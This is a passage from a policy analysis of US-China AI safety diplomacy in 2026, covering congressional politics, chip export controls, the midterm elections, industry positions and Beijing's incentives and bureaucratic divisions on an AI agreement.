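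Six days after the letter, the summit produced something close to the crisis channel. The letter probably didn't cause this, because Bessent met his Chinese counterpart only two days after it was sent, and talks at that level take longer to prepare. But it made the channel politically safer for Trump, since senior Democrats had asked for one in writing. That protection was limited, because only about one in seven House Democrats signed.

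John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, sent Trump a different letter on the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026), he warned Trump against concessions, asked him to do more to keep American AI and chipmaking technology from China, and urged him to dismiss any Chinese objection to arms sales to Taiwan. He also wanted Trump to confront Xi over reports that Chinese entities had helped Iran target strikes that killed American troops.

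The Iran allegation gave Moolenaar his best argument. If the reports were true, a president who announced new cooperation that week would have to explain why Beijing faced no consequences for helping to kill American soldiers. None of the demands in The Straits Times report concerned AI safety talks, but a critic with this view of China could object to an agreement on almost anything.

Senate Democrats criticized Trump on 23 September, the day before his summit with Xi. Chuck Schumer, their leader, said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls" (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set the policy on AI exports by law, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, should have no part in the negotiations. The White House replied that the same Democrats had done nothing while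 Joe Biden's administration let critical technologies go abroad.

Both sides had some evidence. Biden's administration allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips in China, but at Geneva it refused to bargain over its controls. Trump's administration loosened some controls and licensed sales of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, in May 2026, the month of the Beijing summit. Nvidia reported that those sales brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter. Schumer's claim that Trump was giving China what it needed to win the AI race was therefore overstated at the time, although his worry about what Trump might trade away later was more reasonable.

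### Supporting safety talks and chip controls together

Lawmakers who want to talk to China about AI safety often also want to keep chips from it. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a bill requiring location tracking on advanced chips. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, who led the September letter, are senior Democrats on that committee, and none of them voted against the bill.

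These positions are consistent. Chip controls are meant to slow a rival's progress, while an incident channel is meant to prevent a disaster that would hurt both countries. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years it negotiated arms treaties with Moscow. Warren objected to bargaining over chips, and someone could share that objection while supporting the incident channel.

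The combination does make a larger deal harder, because a lawmaker who supports both policies wants China to accept safety rules without the concession on chips it has sought since Geneva. That lawmaker could support another statement like the one at Lima, which avoided the chip dispute, but would probably oppose trading chips for inspections.

Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who was not among the September signers, argued for continued talks two days after the November midterm elections. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. This is a good reason to talk to a government one distrusts, because it relies only on that government's wish to protect itself. But the two countries also spy on each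 other's computer systems, and a shared fear of rogue agents doesn't show that either would admit to losing control of one.

Some former officials say that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument might persuade a hawk, but a hawk could also reply that China's negotiators would learn about American weaknesses. Whether this objection holds depends on what each side discloses, which is one reason the unsettled rules of the incident channel matter in Congress as well as in Beijing.

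### How the parties change roles

Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, while Biden was president, and that year they set up the Select Committee on China, which gave the opposition its own committee for criticizing China policy. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) suggests that the committee's most consequential achievement may have been to make American policy more confrontational. The committee pressed Wall Street and Silicon Valley over their investments in China, and it led the drafting of the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

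Biden signed the TikTok law in April 2024, three weeks before his officials met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI. Pressure from Congress did not prevent the talks, but it left Biden little to gain from offering Beijing anything on technology in an election year.

After Trump returned to office, he put off enforcing the TikTok law several times while he looked for a buyer, and the Republican majorities in Congress let him. Democrats became the ones accusing the president of being soft on China. They chaired no committees and could not schedule votes, so in September 2026 they relied on letters and a news conference.

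An opposition party risks little by calling a president soft on China, because it doesn't have to manage the relationship if Beijing retaliates. The accusation can also divide the president's supporters. Republicans had written or sponsored the chip bills that Schumer wanted to pass, so they could not easily denounce them. The attack also targeted Trump's willingness to allow chip sales, which was the weakest part of his reputation as a hawk.

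Republicans have restrained the tone and timing of their China hawks' criticism more than its substance. Moolenaar framed his September warning to Trump as advice. On 20 November, hours after Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Moolenaar and House Homeland Security Committee chair Andrew Garbarino warned that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. They asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources, which he could do without offending Xi. They did not ask him to abandon the AI talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

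The restraint has failed on the chip bills. In December 2025 congressional leaders left a chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the annual defense bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. In 2026 Republican committee chairs accepted stronger measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three chip bills on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. His was the last approval the bills' supporters needed. One of the bills, from Republican Senator Jim Banks, would stop sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

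The defense bill's delay until after the elections still helped Trump, because he met Xi in September and November without a new vote in Congress against his chip policy.

### Statements, votes and laws

By early December, supporters of chip restrictions had come much closer to changing the law than supporters of AI diplomacy with China, who had made requests and speeches.

| Position | Main supporters | Stage by 4 December 2026 |
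|---|---|---|
| AI safety diplomacy with China | 29 House Democrats; Walkinshaw | Letter and public remarks |
| No concessions to Xi | Moolenaar | Letter |
| Location tracking on advanced chips | Both parties | 42–0 committee vote; leaders agreed to add a version to the defense bill |
| Ban on selling the most advanced chips to China | Banks and others | Leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
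| Federal rules for frontier models (the FRONTIER Act) | Representatives from both parties | House bill |

None of these was law. Neither chamber had voted on the final defense bill, although Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Trump could veto it, but Congress overrode his veto of a defense bill at the end of his first term.

The groups' progress differs partly because they need different things. A president can hold a dialogue without Congress, so supporters of talks may need only a letter that makes the talks easier to defend. Those who want to stop a president from trading chips need a law, because he can ignore a letter.

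If the chip ban passes, Trump will have less to offer Beijing in any bargain that includes chips. The ban could also make a narrow safety agreement easier to defend in Washington, because critics could no longer suspect that Trump had traded the most advanced chips for it.

### What the November midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Three weeks later they had 258 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Xinhua's *The U.S. midterms are done, but the political battles are heating up* (2026). The new Congress meets in January, so Republicans will still control the defense bill if it passes in December.

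Even these large majorities have limits. If every member votes and all the Democrats vote together, they will need this many Republicans:

| Action | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 32 and 11 |

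The midterms therefore make a treaty with China easier to approve than before, but still difficult.

Committee control may matter sooner. Meeks will probably chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (中央社, 2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. Ted Lieu, another signer of the September letter, is on the new House leadership team, according to *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027* (Williams, 2026). Lawmakers who asked for AI talks will therefore gain influence in the House. In the Senate, Warren, one of the sharpest critics of chip sales, is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and is in line to become its chair.

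Bracy notes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats will also be able to issue subpoenas. A committee could ask who will staff the incident channel, or what Bessent believes Xi agreed to in Shenzhen about military AI. These questions might force the administration to settle details it has left vague. They might also expose something Beijing accepted only because it was private, and give opponents a concession to attack.

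The House must also decide in January whether to renew the Select Committee on China. Moolenaar wants to keep it, citing the technology competition in AI and Chinese coercion of American allies (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Meeks wants to put it under the Foreign Affairs Committee. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, and Michael Wessel, a consultant, propose keeping the committee separate and adding realistic cooperation with China to its work, arguing that problems such as AI "cannot be solved without China".

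The committee has no formal jurisdiction, so it works mainly through investigations and publicity. Doshi and Wessel acknowledge that it has generally followed the priorities of the majority that created it. Under Democrats, it could use the same staff and budget that Republicans used to investigate Chinese companies to hold a hearing on how to make the incident channel work. It could also attack Trump's chip sales.

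Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that Congress will pass a strong AI law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. That would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat lead in the House. Trump could still veto the law, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, though Hashim thinks he might sign it after such a heavy defeat. But Hashim wrote the day after the election, and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer was more cautious. Newton recalled that years of debate about social media never produced meaningful regulation from Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

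A testing law could help diplomacy even if it did not mention China. The government would gain staff who can evaluate models, and the American side has lacked such people in its talks with Beijing. A president could then promise China that American companies would do what the law already required, much as the Lima pledge restated existing policy.

However, the election was not a vote for AI talks with China. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, says voters chose candidates who promised controls on AI. Hashim thinks AI mattered in some local races and ballot measures but did not decide the national result. Even if Haven is right, a representative elected on a promise of strict rules at home could campaign against an agreement with Xi.

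### The argument that regulation would hand China the lead

Companies can raise the cost of an AI agreement in Washington by warning that it would help China win the AI race. The warning usually rests on the view that leadership in AI brings economic and military power. Banks told a Senate hearing in June 2026 that the leading nation would "set the terms of the world's economy" (quoted in Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). If American rules delay an American company's new model by three months and Chinese companies keep working, China gains three months.

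The best evidence for this worry is that customers already have a Chinese alternative. The Jerusalem Post reports that in October 2026 the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many AI models, were all Chinese. They can be much cheaper than the best American models and perform nearly as well. If regulation delayed American models or made them more expensive, more businesses might switch. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, though, and its figures don't show what most large companies use.

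Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, sees such warnings as a familiar threat. She says both parties have a history of giving in when technology companies claim that regulation will weaken national security or stop innovation, and she expects the industry to court the new Democratic majority.

The industry also uses the fear of losing to China to argue against limits on chip exports. Industry groups have told congressional leaders that the chip bills would stifle innovation and hand AI supremacy to competitors. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, argued that tracking devices would make foreign buyers distrust American products. That concern is reasonable, but Nvidia also has an obvious interest in keeping a large market open. Banks and Cotton want to restrict chip sales because they also fear losing to China.

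A company's hawkish language about China doesn't reliably show which agreements it would oppose, because worry about China can support opposite policies. Nvidia might benefit from a deal that allowed more chip sales, while a company that builds frontier models might fear a limit on training much more than a chip deal.

The companies' political spending achieved little in the midterms. Hashim reports that Leading the Future, an industry political group, lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups that favor AI safety rules had major wins. This may make members of Congress less afraid of the industry. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and one competitive race is too little evidence to judge how much the industry's money would matter in a normal year.

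### The calls to slow down

In 2026 some of the pressure for limits came from inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. Such an effort would achieve little without China, which has the strongest AI companies outside the United States, so it would require diplomacy with Beijing.

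Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

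These measures would be American law, so Congress could adopt them before China agreed to anything. Amodei is closer to the hawks on chips. In a January 2025 essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek, he argued for strong export controls to keep the United States ahead. Roll Call, citing Axios, describes Anthropic as a notable exception to the industry's lobbying against the chip bills. The two positions are consistent because waiting is less risky for a country with a longer lead.

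The wait could still shrink the American lead over China. If the best Chinese models were six months behind (an invented figure) and Chinese companies kept their pace, one 90-day wait could halve that lead and a second could remove it. The real loss would probably be smaller, because companies could do other work while they waited. Supporters would add that a lead is of little use if a company cannot control the model it has built.

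Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Sacks objected on domestic grounds and demanded nothing of China. Large companies can afford evaluators and long safety reviews more easily than new ones can, and some of the smaller American companies make the open-weight models that Moolenaar wants as an alternative to Chinese ones. But Amodei's plan is for frontier companies, so its effect on smaller developers would depend on which companies Congress counted as frontier companies.

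Executives who ask for limits could give a president some protection from criticism at home, since he could say that the industry wanted them too. This works only if he trusts the executives' motives, and Trump had already dismissed the larger fears about AI as a plot to help China.

A limit that also bound Chinese companies would address the worry about losing the race better than Amodei's law could, provided each country could check that the other was complying. But it would not satisfy Sacks if the largest American companies had helped write it.

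## What makes a deal costly or useful for Beijing?

Xi Jinping has to judge whether an AI agreement with the United States would help or harm China, even though he has no Senate to persuade. He gave his fullest public account of the subject on 17 July 2026 in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), his first keynote in the nine-year history of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He then opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but the complaint fits American export controls and blacklists.

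### What Beijing could gain

Protection from cyberattack is the most concrete benefit. Lizzi Lee argued in May that Claude Mythos had made Chinese officials worry about their networks, and public signs of that worry had appeared by July. In Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the Chinese hosts warned that newer frontier models pose "potential threats to critical infrastructure" in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. They asked the world's leading AI companies to develop models prudently and build in guardrails. Many of those companies are American, so Beijing was partly asking for restraint from others. The hosts also wanted global crisis and emergency mechanisms. The incident channel that Xi and Donald Trump agreed to in September is a two-country version of that idea.

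Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the American focus on terrorists and criminals made talks easier to accept because it moved the discussion from military rivalry to a shared threat. A government can also promise to keep powerful models from criminals without admitting anything about its own hackers.

It is harder to tell how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI systems. Xi told the conference that countries must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this was his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. In January he had raised the idea at a Politburo meeting about future technologies in general. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia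 Group, noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place, while Chinese leaders had usually left it to the end of their remarks. Lu links the change to China's progress in AI, saying that officials had considered the dangers of the most capable models remote while Chinese models lagged.

Official Chinese statements have raised this worry before. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes an official call to preserve humanity's ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee and the national cybersecurity response center published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Carnegie Endowment analysts note that it covers both loss of human control and the risk that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

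Chinese companies seem less concerned. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that the AI companies he heard from around the Shanghai conference treated safety as a matter of following government rules and rarely made loss of control a priority. Paul Triolo was more impressed, and a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Both accounts could be accurate, because Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was describing Xi's speech and China's research institutes.

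*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that follows Chinese safety work. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model in the past year.

Chinese officials may also trust that they can stop a dangerous system themselves. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. These measures would not stop a system running on computers abroad, so Beijing has a reason to want warnings from Washington. Still, Graylin thinks Americans will make more progress by proposing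 joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse than by talking about loss of control.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

AI diplomacy also lets Beijing present China as a "responsible major country", in Xi's words. On 16 July, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Renmin University of China (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that will uphold the United Nations Charter. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programs over five years.

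Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw poorer countries to Chinese technology. She wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is working. Graylin thinks China intended to compete with other institutions, although WAICO's planned work on skills and access to computing is similar to what the UN wants to fund.

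WAICO probably makes a deal with Washington less important for China's reputation, because Beijing can show leadership in Shanghai without conceding anything to the United States. An exclusive bargain between the two strongest AI powers would also fit badly with China's promise of an equal voice for developing countries. Sun Chenghao seems aware of this difficulty, since his essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) insists that cooperation is not meant to create a "G2", a world run by two powers.

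Chinese leaders have pursued both kinds of diplomacy. On 13 October Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest decision-making body, met business leaders and scholars, including Tim Cook, and welcomed their participation in WAICO (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members*, 2026). Ten days later Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that China and the United States should work together on AI and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

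### A stable relationship with Washington

AI talks are useful to Beijing partly because they give the Chinese and US governments another reason to keep meeting, a benefit that has little to do with AI. In November, Liu Haixing, who heads the Communist Party's international department, told a US-China meeting in Beijing that stable relations support peace and prosperity across the Asia-Pacific, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026). A calmer relationship with the United States would also make it easier for China to carry out the five-year economic plan it began in 2026.

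This motive could explain why Beijing agreed to a dialogue before saying what it wanted from it. In September Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that runs some of the unofficial talks, noted that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, so Americans were shaping many of the proposals. If Beijing mainly values the contact, it has little reason to risk an argument over binding terms. No Chinese official has said this, and Beijing may simply have kept its agenda private.

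### What "secure and controllable" means

Xi told the conference that AI must be *anquan kekong*, which his official translation gives as "secure and controllable". *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". American researchers usually use "AI safety" for preventing serious harm from accidents, misuse or loss of control, and "security" for protection against attackers. The official English version of Xi's speech hides some of the connections between his points:

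| Xi's Chinese, translated literally | Official English |
|---|---|
| Ensure that AI has *anquan* and is controllable | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" |
| Give equal weight to development and *anquan* | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| Stretch the concept of national *anquan* | "overstretching the national security concept" |

Xi used the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, both for the quality he wanted in AI and for the "national security" he accused other countries of abusing. He also gave development and *anquan* equal weight, but the English version does not show this.

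"Controllable" is just as broad. Arcesati writes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. The Fudan researchers use it in the last sense when they say China is unlikely to build critical computing systems on foreign supplies it considers "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure". A Chinese model could behave perfectly and still not be controllable in this sense if it depended on chips that Washington could cut off.

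China's AI regulation began with political control. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment) describes how the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, required companies to register and test models before release. It did this mainly for "content security", which meant preventing AI from undermining the existing censorship of online content. Over the past two years, the regulator and the bodies under it have also turned to other dangers, including psychological harm, cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

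China requires testing before release, while testing in the United States remains voluntary, and the two countries may be testing for different things. If they exchanged safety tests, American officials might send a test of whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus, while Chinese officials might include tests for forbidden political content. Graylin reports the objection that such cooperation could legitimize censorship rules the United States opposes. Negotiators could avoid some of this trouble by naming a specific harm that both countries' definitions of unsafe cover, such as helping criminals shut down a power grid.

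### The suspicion of containment

Chinese officials fear that Washington will use safety talks to slow China's technological progress. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China. Analysts often treat such accounts as clues to official thinking, but their posts are not formal government positions.

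China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made a similar point more politely after the September summit. He said the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" and urged Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). "Jointly" is probably the important word, because Beijing fears a brake that Americans design and control.

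American officials have given Beijing reasons for suspicion. As the Fudan researchers point out, Scott Bessent said in May that the United States would apply its own practices and values to AI models and spread them around the world. He also insisted on keeping the American lead. A Chinese official could hear this as an invitation to accept American rules and a permanent American lead.

China and the United States may also disagree about how trust develops. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas China more often believes trust must exist before cooperation. If so, an American offer to start with a small inspection and extend it later could seem reasonable to Washington, while Beijing might think it puts the steps in the wrong order. This generalization has exceptions.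 At Lima, Xi agreed to the pledge on nuclear weapons at a time of deep distrust.

Graylin heard a more practical version of the same position in China. The most common request was that Washington remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists as a sign of good faith. Several people also argued that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because companies short of computing power do less testing. That is plausible, but anyone who wanted more chips would also have a reason to say it. Chinese suspicion can be both sincere and useful in bargaining, and outsiders can't easily separate the two.

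### Opening laboratories to inspection

Inspection would be hard for Beijing to accept even if it trusted American motives. Sun writes that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities is unlikely in the near term. He recommends extending existing statements of principle before attempting military or technical cooperation.

The way Chinese companies train their models probably adds to Beijing's reluctance to allow inspections. According to Graylin, the most advanced Chinese models still rely largely on foreign chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which companies use through partners abroad. An inspector checking a model's safety would probably learn where and on what hardware it was trained, and Washington could use that information to tighten its controls. The Chinese military also monitors commercial AI breakthroughs for its own use, according to Asia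 Society, so a visit to a private laboratory could reveal military interests. Both points are inferences from how the industry works, and Beijing has not given either as a reason.

Access to AI models is a sensitive subject for Americans too. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can assess a model properly without access to it. Officials in Washington can easily take that argument as an attempt to obtain American technology.

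### The refused meetings of July 2026

Chinese companies were already avoiding some American officials. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the commission's first such trip in seven years. They met Chinese officials, scholars, diplomats and business representatives, but leading technology companies would not see them (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, said the failure to get these meetings was "itself a data point".

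Nobody has shown publicly that the Chinese government ordered the refusals, though analysts told Razdan that they reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The companies had their own reasons to refuse. The commission's annual report helps Congress decide how to respond to China's economic and technological development. The United States was also accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. A Moonshot executive who spoke to the commission could hardly have helped the company and might have supplied evidence against it.

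The companies were still talking to some Americans. That same month, heads of Chinese AI laboratories spoke to Graylin about their plans and their relations with the government. The refusals are therefore better evidence of how Chinese companies see Congress than of whether Beijing wants AI talks.

### Why open-weight models complicate a deal

China also has a commercial reason to resist some safety rules. Many of its leading developers release open-weight models, and Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should encourage open source. Schaefer believes the popularity of these models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Graylin says Chinese companies earn little at home from text and general assistant services and that customers abroad are driving their growth.

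A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be harder on China than on the United States, because Chinese developers publish their models more often and nobody can recall a published model. Beijing might reasonably see such a rule as an attack on Chinese business.

Beijing may be reconsidering its position. According to Graylin, Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced models, even though heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing them. The laboratories may not have known about the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or the controls may have been narrower than a general ban. If Beijing did restrict its most capable open-weight models for its own reasons, it would give up much less by promising Washington that it would restrict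 them. The two governments could then make another pledge like the one at Lima.

### Security first or growth first

Chinese officials have to balance a fear of AI with a fear of falling behind. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal report, cites people familiar with the government's thinking who said that too much regulation could leave China second to the United States. But the Party also could not risk letting AI run out of control.

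Different parts of the system are responsible for these concerns. Asia Society places Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, on the security side. He ranks fifth in the Party leadership and oversees the Cyberspace Administration. Ding, who ranks sixth, is on the development side. He oversees economic planning, science and technology, including the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency. Sheehan says China's leaders apparently asked that agency to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT revealed an alarming gap with the United States, although they never announced its new role.

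Cai and Ding have different responsibilities, but there is little public evidence that they lead opposing factions. Ding also talks about common security, and the regulator under Cai has approved many Chinese AI services. According to Asia Society, Xi has divided responsibilities among senior leaders since the last Party Congress and has not put any one of them in charge of all AI policy. This keeps the final decision with Xi but makes it harder for any negotiator to speak for the whole government.

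The two sides also can't be divided simply into supporters and opponents of a deal. The table shows how each side would likely react to several possible terms. These reactions are inferred from each side's responsibilities, because the officials have not stated these views.

| Possible term | Officials who put security first | Officials who put growth first |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Useful alerts, but China would have to admit its own failures | Little cost |
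| Shared tests for dangerous abilities | More knowledge for supervising companies | Possible delays to new models |
| Foreign inspection of laboratories | Loss of secrets | Risk of new sanctions on companies |
| Limits on open-weight models | More control over what companies publish | Fewer customers abroad |

If this is roughly right, the incident channel was a natural place to start, because security officials are the only group it could hurt much, and they would also benefit from it most. Both groups would have reasons to object to foreign inspection.

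### What China's delegation can reveal

Beijing's choice of delegates to AI talks is some evidence of what it wants from the talks. The leader's rank indicates whether the delegation can commit other agencies, and the delegates' expertise suggests which subjects they are ready to discuss. Sheehan finds that the Chinese officials most used to dealing with Americans often have little power, and that the powerful ones often have little experience or interest in such talks.

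Sheehan recommends the Cyberspace Administration for discussions about testing models, perhaps as head of a working group. He considers the planning agency a logical leader for the whole delegation, partly because it has close ties to Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart. If the foreign ministry led instead, Sheehan would expect it to use its arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's work on AI, rather than the regional department that led in Geneva. Asia Society warns that the foreign ministry has neither the rank nor the technical knowledge to direct the agencies that manage AI. Asia Society will watch for Zeng Yi, a respected AI safety scientist, as a sign of how Beijing is approaching the dialogue.

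He Lifeng led the New York talks in September, but reports about who will lead later rounds are unconfirmed. Sheehan, who calls parts of his account informed speculation, mentions reports that Vice Finance Minister Liao Min helped arrange the dialogue. That might give the Finance Ministry a continuing role, although it has little involvement in AI policy.

The rank of the officials China sends to a summit can also be a misleading sign of its interest. China sent a vice minister to the British AI summit in 2023 and a vice premier to the Paris summit in 2025, but the difference may have had as much to do with etiquette as with AI. Sheehan says Chinese leaders believed their invitation to the British summit had come at the last minute, whereas France had invited them early and at a senior level.

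A trade negotiator with several model testers would be a stronger sign of serious intent than a more senior official who came alone. The negotiator could make commitments for the government, and the testers could judge whether those commitments were practical.

### Does an AI deal cost Xi anything at home?

Nationalist opinion could make a concession embarrassing for Xi, even though Chinese voters cannot remove him. When state-linked commentators say that American safety talk is a form of containment, the government has more to explain if it later accepts an American proposal. But it also controls the media outlets it would use to explain itself, so the embarrassment would probably be small for a dialogue and larger for something as visible as American inspectors in a Chinese laboratory.

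Other officials' opinions of a deal matter more. A deal that revealed Chinese secrets could damage even a powerful leader's standing with the security services, though it is unclear whether anyone could punish Xi for such a mistake. He has removed senior military officers and divided authority among his colleagues. Those moves are signs of strength, but they could also mean that he worries about rivals. The public record does not show that any rival opposes AI talks.

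Officials below Xi have clearer reasons for caution. Graylin reports that the Party judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. These leaders gain nothing on those measures by reducing a danger that China shares with the United States, and a strict safety rule could hurt the first three. Xi's support for the dialogue protects officials who take part, but probably only within the limits he has approved. They would have little reason to propose a more ambitious deal themselves.

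The next Party Congress, due in 2027, could increase this caution. The Congress decides who enters the top leadership, so ambitious officials have more to lose from a mistake in the months beforehand. Xi may also want calm relations with Washington during that period, which would make talks more likely, but not necessarily concessions. Both expectations are based on how Chinese politics usually works, not on evidence about AI policy.

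Xi would also take a risk by trusting the United States. Graylin found that people in China were willing to cooperate but doubted Washington would keep its promises. If Xi publicly endorsed a major agreement and the next American president abandoned it, critics in Beijing could say he had weakened Chinese companies for nothing. A parallel statement like the Lima pledge carries less of this risk.

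## Is agreement easier when one country leads in AI or when they are level?

Any serious AI agreement would affect the race between the United States and China, so each government's interest in one depends partly on who is ahead. A leader has room to slow down and can ask for good terms, but may see no reason to do either while it is winning. A follower gains from an agreement that limits the leader but will resist terms that make its second place permanent. If the two countries are level, each can hurt the other, but each may fear that one small concession will decide the race.

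American officials have used the race as a reason not to slow down. On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before the Washington summit, Scott Bessent said a pause was impossible "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

### How far behind is China?

The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, usually stated in months. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates it with an index that combines many tests. From 2023 to around the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

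In April 2026 the US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that a new Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, released that June. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of a Claude model from February. The release dates suggest gaps of about six and four months, although CAISI doesn't state its results that way.

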